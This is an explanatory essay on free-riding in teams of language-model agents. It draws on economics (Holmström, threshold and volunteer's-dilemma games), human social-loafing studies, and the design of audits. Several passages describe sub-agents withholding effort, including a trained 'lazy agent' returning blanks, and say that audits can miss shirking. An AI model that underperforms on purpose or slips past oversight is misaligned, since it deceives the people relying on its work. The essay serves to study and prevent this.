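# Free-riding and withheld effort in teams of AI agents

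## Sub-agents, effort and shared success

Free-riding in a team means benefiting from what the team produces while leaving the work to others. Economists and psychologists have long studied it in people, and it is now a question for software too, because many AI systems split a task among several language models. Each model runs as an agent, which means it works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine and using the results to decide what to do next. One agent or program, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. Often only the combined result is judged.

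Suppose a user asks which European cities have cut traffic deaths since 2015, and how. The orchestrator assigns each of five sub-agents a different group of countries and combines their findings into one report. A grader passes the report if at least four of the five parts are sound. The threshold, the number of agents that must do their work for the team to succeed, is therefore four. An agent is pivotal if exactly three of the other four parts are sound, because its own work then decides the grade. If all four of the other parts are sound, the fifth agent can open one page, guess the rest, and still share in the pass, which is free-riding. Shirking is a broader term for withholding any effort the agent could have supplied, whether or not the others make up for it.

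Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real system of this kind. A lead agent starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each searches within its own context window (the text a model can take in at once) and returns a condensed finding. To evaluate the system, Anthropic had another language model give each output a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, using criteria such as accuracy, completeness and sensible use of tools. In an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Teams have since grown considerably. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites Moonshot's self-reported figures of up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system.

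The orchestrator sees what each sub-agent hands in but mostly can't see the work behind it, and a confident summary written after reading one page can look a lot like one written after reading thirty. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons. A sub-agent has read things that never enter the orchestrator's context window, nobody can readily infer a model's behaviour from its parameters, and the reasoning that led to an answer usually stays with the agent that produced it. Economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard, which arises when effort is burdensome to the agent and hidden from the principal, the party that relies on that effort.

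An orchestrator's limited view of its sub-agents' work is partly a design choice. Tool calls leave logs, and Anthropic added full tracing to its system when users complained that agents were missing obvious information. But an orchestrator that reread everything its sub-agents had read would gain little by delegating.

### What effort is, and what makes it costly

For a language model, effort is work it can do or skip, such as writing more reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which a model works through a problem before answering), making another tool call, or checking a figure against its source. Warning another agent also takes effort. The sub-agent covering Scandinavia might notice that a statistical office changed its definition of a road death in 2018, which would spoil a colleague's comparison. Sending a warning would not help with its own part of the task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent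 Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of help with a game in which an agent gives up some of its own reward to acquire information that another agent needs. The game measures separately whether the agent acquires the information, whether it passes it on, whether the recipient uses it, and how the team does, because a bad team result alone would not show which step failed.

Most of a subagent's effort is easy to count, in tokens or tool calls. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web. But a low count isn't necessarily a sign of shirking, since an agent may stop after four searches because the fourth answered the question. Anthropic's early agents did too much, launching 50 subagents for simple queries and searching endlessly for sources that did not exist. Its engineers then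 wrote effort guidelines into the prompts, which called for one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison.

It is less obvious why effort should be a burden to a model, which earns no wage and does not tire. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) applies the economics of team free-riding to AI agents by treating computing resources as the individual cost and the system's success as the shared benefit. But the operator pays for the computing, so that cost can affect an agent's behaviour only if something in the agent's situation or training connects the two.

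A token budget is one such connection. An agent limited to 20,000 tokens has fewer left for its own search whenever it checks a colleague's figure. A stated payoff is another. For example, an agent may read in its prompt that it loses two points for each search and that every member gains ten if the team succeeds. The reward used in training can be a third. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so a score that subtracts points for length will favour short outputs, including ones that are short because the model skipped the work. None of these requires the model to experience anything as a burden.

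### How a model without wages could come to shirk

The simplest cause of free-riding is the prompt. If it describes a game with point deductions for effort and point rewards, and doing nothing scores best, a model that does nothing may just be solving the problem it was given. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), which designs a contribution game for teams of language models, says that such agents do not inherently maximise utility but behave roughly rationally under suitable conditions. Games of this kind give clean evidence because the experimenter knows exactly how many points are deducted for effort. They tell us less about a system like Anthropic's, where the prompts described give guidelines on effort but no points.

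Training can also lead agents to free-ride, even when the prompt contains no payoff. If every member of a team receives the same reward when the team succeeds, an agent that contributed nothing is rewarded too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports such a "lazy agent", a model that often returned blanks after training while its partner did the work. It is hard to tell from outside how much deployed systems have been trained this way. Shared rewards appear in 10 of the 84 works that Zhang catalogued, and hybrid rewards in 15. Moonshot has published that it trained Kimi's orchestration, but there is no disclosure in the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code of whether coordination between agents was a training target.

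Agents might also withhold effort by imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of committees whose members didn't read the papers and group projects that one student finished alone. A model whose prompt says it is one of five teammates might behave like the people in those accounts who left the work to others. This is a guess based on how models learn, and it should carry little weight until someone tests it.

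The three routes to shirking lead to different predictions. Shirking that comes from a stated payoff should change when the experimenter changes the payoff. A habit learned in team training should be weaker or absent in the same model before that training. Imitation should appear even when the prompt only mentions teammates, without stating payoffs, and the model has had no team training.

A model could take any of these routes without a hidden agenda. Rauba and colleagues base much of their argument on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and cite experiments where models deceived their overseers. Scheming could lead an agent to hold back work, but a model could also return a blank without pursuing any goal, because blanks went unpunished in training. Shirking is therefore not by itself evidence of scheming.

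### What people do in groups

Experiments on the human behaviour that a model might be imitating began with Max Ringelmann, who in the 1880s measured how hard people pulled on a load. According to *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979), one person pulled with an average of 63 kg, three together with 160 kg, and eight with 248 kg, about half the total of eight separate pulls. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) went back to the original article and found that he was a French agricultural engineer with a side interest in comparing groups, not a German psychologist who never published the study, as the 1979 paper had said. Ringelmann attributed the loss mainly to poor coordination, with people pulling out of step, but was aware that motivation might also matter.

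Later experiments separated reduced effort from poor coordination. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) had people pull a rope alone while believing that others were pulling with them, which ruled out bad timing. Effort still fell with the first and second imagined teammates, then levelled off. Latané and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shouting. Six men at a time wore blindfolds and headphones that drowned out the room, and on some trials a man shouted alone while believing he was in a group. Men shouted at 82% of their solo intensity when they believed one other person was shouting, and at 74% when they believed five others were. Real groups of six reached 36% of their combined capacity. Of the 64 percentage points lost, 26 therefore came from reduced effort, which the experimenters named social loafing, and 38 from faulty coordination. Loafing also occurs in other kinds of work.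 *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* reports that average individual effort in its largest teams was roughly 30% below that of people working independently.

The bystander effect is the nearest human parallel to an agent that fails to warn a colleague. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms connected by intercom and played them a recording of another participant having a seizure. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four. The samples were small, with 13 students who believed they were alone and 13 who believed there were four other listeners. Darley and Latané argued that when people cannot see what the other listeners are doing, each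 can assume that somebody is already acting. The students who did not report the seizure did not seem indifferent, since many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

Output per agent might well fall as a team of language models grows, and the curve might look just like Ringelmann's, but this would not show that the models were withholding effort. The cause could be vague instructions or duplicated searches. Proposed explanations for loafing in people include saving strength for the trials that count and suspecting that others are slacking, and neither has an established counterpart in a language model. The experimental design is more useful here than the finding. Latané and colleagues separated lost effort from lost coordination by keeping the task fixed and changing only what each person believed about the group. An experimenter can change what a language model is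 told about its group with one line in a prompt.

### Telling shirking from its look-alikes

A shortfall counts as shirking when three things hold:

1. The agent could do the work.
2. It did less than it does alone, or less than it does when someone can see its contribution.
3. The shortfall varies with incentives or with observability.

Suppose the sub-agent covering the Baltic countries opens thirty pages and gets the figures right when its assignment doesn't mention a team. When it is told that four others are working alongside it and that only the joint report will count, it opens ten pages and guesses. When it is also told that the orchestrator will read its log, it opens thirty again. That agent was shirking in the second case. If it opens ten pages and guesses in all three cases, the team isn't the cause of its low effort.

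The third condition controls for the team prompt being longer and busier than the solo one, which might degrade an agent's work on its own. The solo run also has to cover the same part of the task, because an agent that skips a search when another agent has already posted the answer is saving effort sensibly. A model that has learned in training to return blanks may do so whatever rewards or penalties the prompt describes, so testing for trained habits requires varying the training reward instead.

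Several other failures leave the same hole in the final report:

- Inability: the Baltic agent cannot read the scanned tables that hold the figures, and fails just as badly alone.
- Conformity: an agent works out that deaths fell by 40%, sees that three colleagues wrote 25%, and reports 25%.
- Failed coordination: in an early version of Anthropic's system, two subagents duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains while another studied the 2021 car-chip crisis.
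- Broken output format: an agent finds the right number but leaves out a closing bracket, so the orchestrator's software discards the reply and records a blank.

Conformity and shirking are hard to tell apart in practice. An agent has conformed if it works out its own answer and then copies the group's, while one that copies to avoid working out an answer has shirked, provided the other conditions hold. Because the final answers are identical, only a record of what the agent did before it answered can separate the two. Blanks are also ambiguous, since a lazy agent and a missing bracket can produce the same empty line. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* therefore estimates how much each agent's actions influenced what followed, in addition to counting blanks, and compares the trained pair with an untrained one.

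## Theory: when withholding effort pays

Economists first treated free-riding in teams as a measurement problem. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can weigh the day's load, but no one can tell from the weight how hard each man lifted. Similarly, a grader who sees only the finished report on traffic deaths can't tell how hard each of the five sub-agents behind it worked. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström modeled mathematically how much effort members supply when each considers only its own payoff.

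### How sharing the output weakens the reason to work

Let eᵢ be agent i's effort, cᵢ(eᵢ) the cost of that effort to the agent, and Y the value of the team's output, which depends on everyone's effort. Agent i receives a share aᵢ of Y, and the shares add up to 1. Its payoff is aᵢY − cᵢ(eᵢ).

A little more effort from agent i raises output at the rate dY/deᵢ and raises the agent's own cost at the rate cᵢ′. The agent receives only the fraction aᵢ of the extra output but bears all of the extra cost, so it stops working harder when

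aᵢ × dY/deᵢ = cᵢ′

The team as a whole receives all of the extra output. Its total payoff, which is Y minus everyone's costs, is highest when

dY/deᵢ = cᵢ′

If each further unit of effort burdens the agent more than the last, the agent stops before it reaches the level that is best for the team. The missing effort would benefit the team more than it would burden the agent, but it would leave the agent worse off.

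Suppose five agents share the output equally, each unit of effort adds 10 points to it, and e units of effort cost an agent e²/2 points, so that the marginal cost is e. The team does best if everyone supplies 10 units. But an agent receives only 2 of the 10 points that each unit adds, so it stops at 2 units. When all five stop there, each ends up with 18 points, whereas each would have 50 if they all supplied 10. A selfish agent that understands this still does better by supplying 2 units, because if the other four supply 10 each, it gets 82 points and leaves them with 34 each.

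The cost in these formulas covers everything the agent gives up. In the game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent that looks up a fact for a colleague pays a fee and forgoes a reward for answering a question of its own, so the lookup would have a cost even without the fee.

### What Holmström proved

Equal shares are only one way to divide the output. A team could also pay bonuses when output reaches a target, or fine everyone when it falls short. Holmström proved that under certain conditions no such rule produces the efficient level of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes named after Holmström's paper, sets out the conditions in full:

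- There are at least two agents. Each chooses its effort on a continuous scale, and nobody else can observe the choice.
- Output depends only on the agents' efforts, without any luck. It rises smoothly with each agent's effort and shows no increasing returns.
- Each agent cares only about its pay minus the cost of its effort, and that cost rises smoothly, at a rate that never falls.
- The outcome that is best for the team requires some effort from every agent and leaves a surplus.
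- Pay depends only on total output, and the payments always add up to exactly that output. Economists call this budget balance.

Under these conditions, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no agent can gain by changing only its own.

If the sharing rule is smooth, an agent supplies the efficient effort only if its pay rises by a full point for each one-point rise in output. But budget balance means the agents' combined pay rises by only one point, so the condition cannot hold for two or more agents at once. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it does not cover rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for hitting a target.

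The full proof covers those too. Suppose output comes in one point below the efficient level. Any of the five agents could have caused the shortfall and saved about one point of effort, because at the efficient level the last point of output takes about one point of effort to produce. Since nobody knows which agent it was, the rule must take about one point from every agent to deter them all, which is about five points in total. But output has fallen by only one point, so under budget balance total pay can fall by only one.

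The theorem does not apply to a team that can throw output away. In the example above, giving each agent 60 points if output reaches 500, and nothing otherwise, would make the efficient effort an equilibrium.

The theorem allows agents to supply some effort. In the example, each supplies 2 units, a fifth of the efficient amount, because the first units cost less than a fifth of what they yield. Yu and Pant describe Holmström's result as universal shirking, which is right if shirking means doing less than would be best for the team. But they also write that collective output "collapses" when all members reason selfishly, which the theorem does not establish. In their own model, output is proportional to total effort raised to a power β. If β is below 1, the first bit of effort has an enormous return, so zero effort by everyone is not an equilibrium as long as that effort has a finite cost.

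Later work found ways around the theorem that still balance the budget. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, showed that teams whose members choose from a finite list of actions can generally sustain full efficiency. Sub-agents often face such choices, such as whether to open a source. The proof above relies on every agent being able to lower output by the same tiny amount. If the team loses 3 points when agent A skips a check and 4 points when agent B does, the total shows who skipped, and the rule can transfer a fine from that agent to the others. Legros and Matthews also showed that many teams in which effort varies continuously can come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally takes an inefficient action on purpose, though how close depends on how large a loss the partners can bear.

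Measuring the output in more than one way can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for efficiency under budget balance: the number of effort choices in the team, divided by one less than the number of agents, must be smaller than the number of separate measures of output. Five agents with one effort choice each give 5/4, so two measures are generally enough. A grader that scores accuracy and completeness separately might supply them, but a pass or fail doesn't show the separate scores or whether the output is missing 3 points or 4.

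Risk aversion offers another way around the theorem. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) points out that Holmström's proof assumes agents value every extra unit of money equally. If agents dislike risk enough, or can bear large enough fines, the threat of a random fine can keep them working. When output falls short, a "scapegoat" rule picks one agent at random to pay a heavy fine and divides the money among the others. Rasmusen found that a "massacre" rule, which punishes everyone except one randomly chosen winner, works in more cases. For either rule to work on language models, they would have to treat points the way a cautious person treats money.

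Budget balance often fails when developers train language models, although it is a natural assumption about a firm dividing its revenue. A developer can copy the score, giving every agent the whole team reward instead of a fraction of it. Each agent's share is then 1, so its private condition for stopping is the same as the team's. Free-riding under a fully shared score therefore needs an explanation other than reward splitting. One is a threshold for success, because an agent may expect the team to pass or fail whatever it does.

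### Three ways in which effort leads to success

In the simplest case, the group's output depends on the sum of its members' efforts, which experimenters usually study with the linear public goods game. For example, five players each start with 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each point contributed becomes 2 points for the group but returns only 0.4 of a point to the player who contributed it. A selfish player therefore keeps everything, whatever the others do. If all five are selfish, each ends up with 10 points, when each could have had 20 if everyone had contributed everything. The same conclusion holds whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and less than the number of players.

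Here theory does predict zero effort because, unlike in Holmström's setting, a player gives up the same amount for every point contributed, including the first, and always gets back less than that. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* studies a version in which players only choose whether to take part and each additional participant adds less than the one before. It treats this version as a special case of a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

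Many tasks given to teams of agents are not additive. The report on traffic deaths needs only four sound parts, and a fifth adds nothing to the grade. More generally, suppose a team of n agents succeeds if at least m of them work. If the team succeeds, every agent gains v, including those that did not work. Each agent that works loses c.

Consider one agent, and let X be the number of the other n − 1 agents who work. If the agent works, the team succeeds when X is at least m − 1. If it doesn't, the team succeeds only when X is at least m. The two cases differ only when X is exactly m − 1, which is when the agent is pivotal. Working therefore raises its expected gain by v × Pr(X = m − 1), and a selfish agent works if

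v × Pr(pivotal) ≥ c

If each of the others works with probability p, independently of the rest, then

Pr(pivotal) = C(n−1, m−1) × p^(m−1) × (1−p)^(n−m)

The term C(n−1, m−1) is the number of ways to choose m − 1 agents from the other n − 1. The remaining terms give the chance that the m − 1 chosen agents work and the rest do not.

For a team of five the chances are:

| Threshold m | Pr(pivotal) if p = 0.9 | Pr(pivotal) if p = 0.5 | Pr(pivotal) if p = 0.1 |
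|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.6561 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 0.25 | 0.2916 |
| 3 | 0.0486 | 0.375 | 0.0486 |
| 4 | 0.2916 | 0.25 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |

With v set to 1, these numbers are also the largest c at which working is still worthwhile. If an agent loses two points for each search and success gives every member ten, c/v is 0.2 for an agent whose part takes one search, so it should search if its chance of being pivotal is at least 0.2. When it expects each colleague to work with probability 0.9, it should search only if the team needs four or five sound parts.

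Spare capacity therefore encourages free-riding. A team of five that needs only three succeeds 99% of the time if each member works with probability 0.9. That reliability is a good reason to build in spare capacity, but it leaves each member with less than a 5% chance of changing the outcome. If the team needs all five, nobody can free-ride, because the team fails if even one agent is idle. But an agent may still stop working because it expects the others to fail anyway. If each agent works with probability 0.5, any one agent's effort changes the outcome only 6% of the time.

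An agent that thinks its colleagues can't read their sources has the same reason to give up as one that thinks they won't bother to, so one agent's inability can lead another to shirk.

The size of each agent's private share also matters. If the five agents split a single prize of 10 points instead of receiving 10 each, v falls from 10 to 2. A search that costs 2 points is then worthwhile only for an agent that is certain to be pivotal.

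### Who works in equilibrium

The rule tells an agent what to do given a belief about the others, but the others are choosing too. Suppose c is greater than zero and less than v, and that each agent either works or doesn't, without randomising. There are then at most two kinds of equilibrium:

- Exactly m agents work. Each of them is pivotal and would lose v − c by stopping, while each of the others already enjoys the success and would pay c for nothing.
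- Nobody works, if m is at least 2. An agent that started working alone would pay c and the team would still fail.

No other number of working agents is stable. If more than m work, any one of them can stop without causing the task to fail. If some work but fewer than m, the task fails anyway, so each is wasting effort.

If the team needs three of its five agents, there are ten ways to pick the three. All ten are equally good for the team, but every agent prefers those in which it is idle. An orchestrator can settle this by naming three agents, but it then has no backup if one of them cannot do the work.

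#### One is enough: the volunteer's dilemma

When m is 1, the game is the volunteer's dilemma, which *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced. Each player would rather someone else acted, but they all lose if nobody does. Sub-agents face this dilemma when several of them notice that a statistical office has changed its definitions and any one of them could warn the team.

Diekmann (1993) remarks that agents usually cannot reach the equilibria with a single volunteer without coordination. When the agents are identical, theorists look for an equilibrium in which they all act with the same probability. An agent is willing to randomise only if acting and waiting are equally good, so the probability that nobody else acts must equal c/v. If each agent waits with probability q, then q^(n−1) = c/v, which gives q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1)).

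When c/v is 0.2, the chance that nobody acts is 4% for two agents, 13% for five and 17% for ten, and it approaches 20% as the group grows. Acting and waiting have the same expected payoff, so each agent can expect v − c, the payoff from volunteering for certain, whatever the group size.

Diekmann connected the model with Darley and Latané's seizure experiment. As the model predicts, each person was less likely to help when they believed more people were listening. The model also predicts that the chance of anybody helping falls as the group grows, but the results don't show this. If the imaginary listeners had been real and had acted independently at the observed rates, at least one person would have reported the seizure about 85% of the time with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The samples were small, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

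People may help more often than the model predicts, partly because some want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Any recipient could volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help the member who had missed out, and only the first volunteer would pay. Between 15% and 36% of participants, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn the volunteer's identity, volunteered at the first possible instant. Someone who preferred that another person pay would have little reason to volunteer so quickly. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that enough people who want to be the one who helps can overcome free-riding, unless the task needs widespread participation.

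The prediction about group size also depends on the cost of volunteering. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that this cost falls exponentially as more people volunteer, and finds that larger groups may then succeed more often if the cost is low enough.

#### Some are enough: threshold public goods

*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analysed the general case, in which a good is provided only if enough people contribute. It compared a rule that refunds contributions after a failure with one that doesn't. Under both, it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number of people to contribute. When people randomise whether to contribute, each equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more people contribute on average. This makes sense because a refund removes the risk of losing a contribution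 when the good isn't provided. A sub-agent can't recover tokens it has used, so it normally faces the harder case, without refunds. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) suggest that a threshold can also help people cooperate by giving them a focal point, or obvious target.

If all agents work with the same probability p, the chance of being pivotal is zero when nobody works and zero when everybody does. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows that this chance rises to a single peak at p = (m−1)/(n−1) and then falls. If the ratio of cost to value, c/v, is below that peak, two positive values of p leave an agent indifferent between working and not. For five agents, a threshold of three and c/v at 0.2, the two values are about 0.24 and 0.76.

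The lower value, 24%, is a tipping point. If agents expect each other to work less often than that, each does better by not working, and effort falls to zero. If they expect more, each does better by working, and effort rises until each agent works about 76% of the time and the team succeeds in 91% of attempts. The same agents with the same payoffs can therefore settle at either level of effort, depending on what they expect of one another.

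Nöldeke and Peña prove that if the group grows while the threshold stays the same, both the chance of success and each agent's expected payoff fall in the best equilibrium of this kind. If the team in the example doubles to ten agents and still needs three to work, each works about 36% of the time and the team succeeds in only 77% of attempts. In one of Nöldeke and Peña's examples, with a threshold of six and the same cost, groups of more than 22 produce nothing.

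The result applies to agents that cannot tell their roles apart. Identical copies of a model with identical prompts come close to this condition, but the result need not hold if an orchestrator gives each copy a different job.

McBride (2003) found that a little more uncertainty about the threshold increases participation when success is valuable enough to each person and decreases it when success is worth little. The table shows how this can happen. Suppose five agents go from knowing that the threshold is three to knowing only that it is two, three or four, each equally likely. If p is 0.9, the chance of being pivotal rises from 0.05 to 0.11, so an agent with c/v at 0.1 will start working. If p is 0.5, the chance falls from 0.375 to 0.29, so an agent with c/v at 0.3 will stop. Vague grading criteria might therefore encourage effort when agents expect most of their teammates to work.

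#### Everyone must work: the stag hunt

When m equals n, the game resembles the stag hunt. In that story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, and each can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and so is everyone chasing hares. The hare corresponds to the effort an agent saves by not working. Nöldeke and Peña note that economists call the case where everyone must contribute an assurance problem, since each person is willing to contribute if sure that the others will.

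An agent in such a team works if p^(n−1) is at least c/v, where n is the team size and p is the probability it assigns to each of the others working. If c/v is 0.2, p must be at least 0.2 in a team of two, 0.67 in a team of five, and 0.92 in a team of twenty.

Legros and Matthews found that, unlike in Holmström's teams, budget balance and efficiency are compatible in teams with Leontief technology, where output depends on whichever input is scarcest. In these teams, one more unit of output requires one more unit of effort from every member. At the efficient level, the value of that unit of output equals the sum of the members' marginal costs, so the team can divide it in a way that covers each member's cost.

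### What the theory assumes about an agent

The models assume that every agent knows the size of the team, the threshold, the effort a contribution takes and the value of success. A sub-agent may know only its own assignment. If it doesn't know that others are working on the same question or that three sound answers are enough, it has no grounds to conclude that its own work is unnecessary. Whether it free-rides may then depend on its assumptions about its situation, which the formula doesn't specify.

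They also assume that agents are selfish. An agent that cares somewhat about its teammates' payoffs acts as if its own share were larger. In the example with five equal shares, an agent that values a teammate's point half as much as its own values the 10 points added by each unit of effort as 6 points, and supplies 6 units instead of 2. Yu and Pant call this welfare internalisation and suggest that developers could build it into artificial agents through a reward with several objectives. Training to be helpful may already give language models something similar. Some of the models tested in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* understood that helping would lower their own payoff and often helped anyway.

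The threshold rule also depends on the assumption that an agent's work is sound if it tries and worthless if it doesn't, but a language model's guesses are sometimes right. If an agent's part is sound with probability s when it does the research and g when it guesses, research is worthwhile only if (s − g) × v × Pr(pivotal) is at least c. Suppose c/v = 0.2, four of the five parts must be sound, and each colleague's part is sound with probability 0.9. The agent's chance of being pivotal is then 0.29, so it should do the research if research always succeeds and guesses always fail. If research succeeds 80% of the time and guessing 50%, the expected benefit of research falls to 0.09v, which is less than c, and the agent should guess.

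Teams of language models probably break the independence assumption more often than any other. Copies of one model that read similar prompts tend to make similar choices, so when one agent in a team of five leaves the work to the others, all five may be doing the same. If all five always chose alike, a threshold of three would provide no spare capacity, because the team would have either five workers or none. The formula would then be a misleading guide to the team's reliability, even if each agent followed it perfectly.

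Finally, the theory describes agents that choose whether to work, but a model that returns a blank may be following a trained habit without weighing anything up. The equilibria can still be informative about training. Nöldeke and Peña point out that when more rewarding behaviour gradually becomes more common, the outcome where nobody works and the one with the most effort are both stable, with an unstable tipping point between them. Reinforcement learning works in a roughly similar way, though with much noisier feedback. If it followed the same path, then in a team of five that needs three members to work, agents that began by working 20% of the time would learn to do nothing, and agents that began at 30% would learn to work about three-quarters of the time.

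## Theory: what monitoring and contracts can change

Under the threshold rule, an agent works if v × Pr(pivotal) is at least c. In a team with spare capacity that product is often too small, so the principal needs another way to make shirking costly, such as an audit. Suppose the principal inspects each agent's log with probability q and takes P points from any agent it finds shirking. An agent that works avoids an expected loss of qP, so it works if

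v × Pr(pivotal) + qP ≥ c

In this example, a team of five agents succeeds if at least three of them work. Success is worth 1 point to each agent, working lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 points, and each agent expects each colleague to work with probability 0.9. An agent's chance of being pivotal is 0.0486, which offsets 0.0486 of the 0.1 points lost by working, so qP must offset the other 0.0514. If P is 0.5, the principal has to audit each agent about 10.3% of the time.

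Without audits, these agents can settle at working about 85% of the time, and auditing at that rate raises this to 90%. The more they work, the less likely each is to be pivotal, so each further gain takes more auditing. If every colleague is certain to work, an agent has no chance of being pivotal and qP has to cover the whole cost of working, which means auditing 20% of the time. Just above 20%, working is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, so the equilibrium in which nobody works disappears. At 10.3% that equilibrium survives, because an agent that starts working alone incurs a cost of 0.1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.0514.

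Auditing only after failures would save a lot of reading, but it would give this team little reason to work. If one agent shirks and the other four work, the team still succeeds about 95% of the time. Even if the principal audited every failure, P would have to be about 0.98 to deter shirking, nearly as much as success is worth.

Audits can also go wrong. An auditor might accept a confident summary that had no research behind it, or flag an agent that stopped early because it had found the answer. If an audit catches shirking with probability d and wrongly flags a working agent with probability f, working lowers the expected penalty by only qP(d − f), and the condition becomes

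v × Pr(pivotal) + qP(d − f) ≥ c

When d is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the required audit rate rises from 10.3% to 14.7%. A false alarm weakens the incentive as much as a missed case of shirking. If the auditor flags working agents as often as idle ones, no penalty is large enough to deter shirking.

Because only the product of q and P matters, the principal could audit half as often and double the penalty. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar trade-off when a user pays an AI provider by results and can buy a second, closer check. If the user can commit to checking at random, they can always save money by checking less often and paying more when a check goes well. The cost of checking can then fall towards zero, and no contract is best because a more extreme one always saves more. A provider with even the slightest dislike of risk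 would refuse these extreme contracts. The paper obtains a best contract by assuming either that the user cannot commit to a checking rate or that a check can never raise the payment.

Many contract models also rule out fines. This assumption, known as limited liability, requires that payments never be negative (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*). P then has to be a bonus that the agent forfeits, so the principal must be willing to pay it to every agent that passes.

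### Who monitors the monitor

Auditing takes effort too, and an auditor that approves every log unread may never get caught. In 1972, Alchian and Demsetz proposed that one person specialise in monitoring the others, pay them agreed amounts, and keep whatever is left. A careless monitor then earns less. The monitor can also change the terms or replace members of the team, and Alchian and Demsetz used this combination of rights to explain why firms have owners.

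An orchestrator has some of the owner's powers, since it can open logs and drop a sub-agent that returns nothing useful. But the company running the system keeps the surplus, so the company has the owner's motive to monitor. The orchestrator has that motive only if training or some other reward supplies it.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a supervisor that also needs an incentive. The principal sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort, and the noise grows faster than the team. Each agent's pay rises by b for each point of measured output. If a point is worth 1 to the principal, the best b for a team of n agents is

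b = 1 / (1 + r × k × G(n) × σ²)

where r is the agents' aversion to risk, k sets the cost of effort, and G(n)σ² is the variance of the noise. More noise makes pay less predictable, so the principal weakens the bonus. But if it can also choose the size of the team, it does better to cut the number of agents, which reduces the noise and lets it keep the bonus stronger. When the noise variance grows with the square of team size, b stays at one half however noisy the measure is, and quadrupling σ² halves the team. Ray's abstract says without qualification that the best incentives do not vary, but the proof gives exact invariance only when G(n) is a power of n. Otherwise the bonus falls, though by less than it would in a team of fixed size.

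The supervisor can spend resources on making the measure more accurate. Nobody sees how much it spends, so the principal ties the supervisor's pay to the team's measured output. The supervisor then monitors because accurate measurement makes its own pay steadier. This works only if there is risk aversion. When r is zero, the supervisor spends nothing on monitoring, and the reason for keeping the team small also disappears. Ray suggests that machines might avoid risk because very low payoffs could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. That could apply to an agent managing its own account, but it is unlikely to apply to a sub-agent that exists for one task. The practical advice to use fewer agents when their work is hard to measure is sensible for other reasons too, including that each agent's effort is less likely to decide the outcome as spare capacity grows.

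Workers can also check one another, but checking properly takes effort, so they need a reason to do it. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) study this problem with a model of a research team in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*. Tasks lie along a line, each with an answer of A or B, and nearby tasks are more likely to share an answer. A worker that makes an effort learns the answer to its task, while one that shirks reports something unrelated to the truth. The principal knows only the answer at the start of the line and has to base pay on how the reports compare.

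Suppose a worker earns a bonus for matching its neighbour's report. Effort raises the chance of a match above one half if the neighbour worked, but leaves it at one half if the neighbour shirked. When two workers check only each other, they may therefore both work or both shirk.

Ichihashi and colleagues find that the cheapest contract that makes everyone working the only outcome for rational workers is a chain of checks. The principal checks the nearest worker's report against an answer it already knows, so that worker has a reason to work whatever the others do. That worker's report is then reliable enough to check the next worker's, and so on. An earlier worker's pay never depends on a later worker's report, even though that report would be informative, so the chain costs more than mutual checking when mutual checking works.

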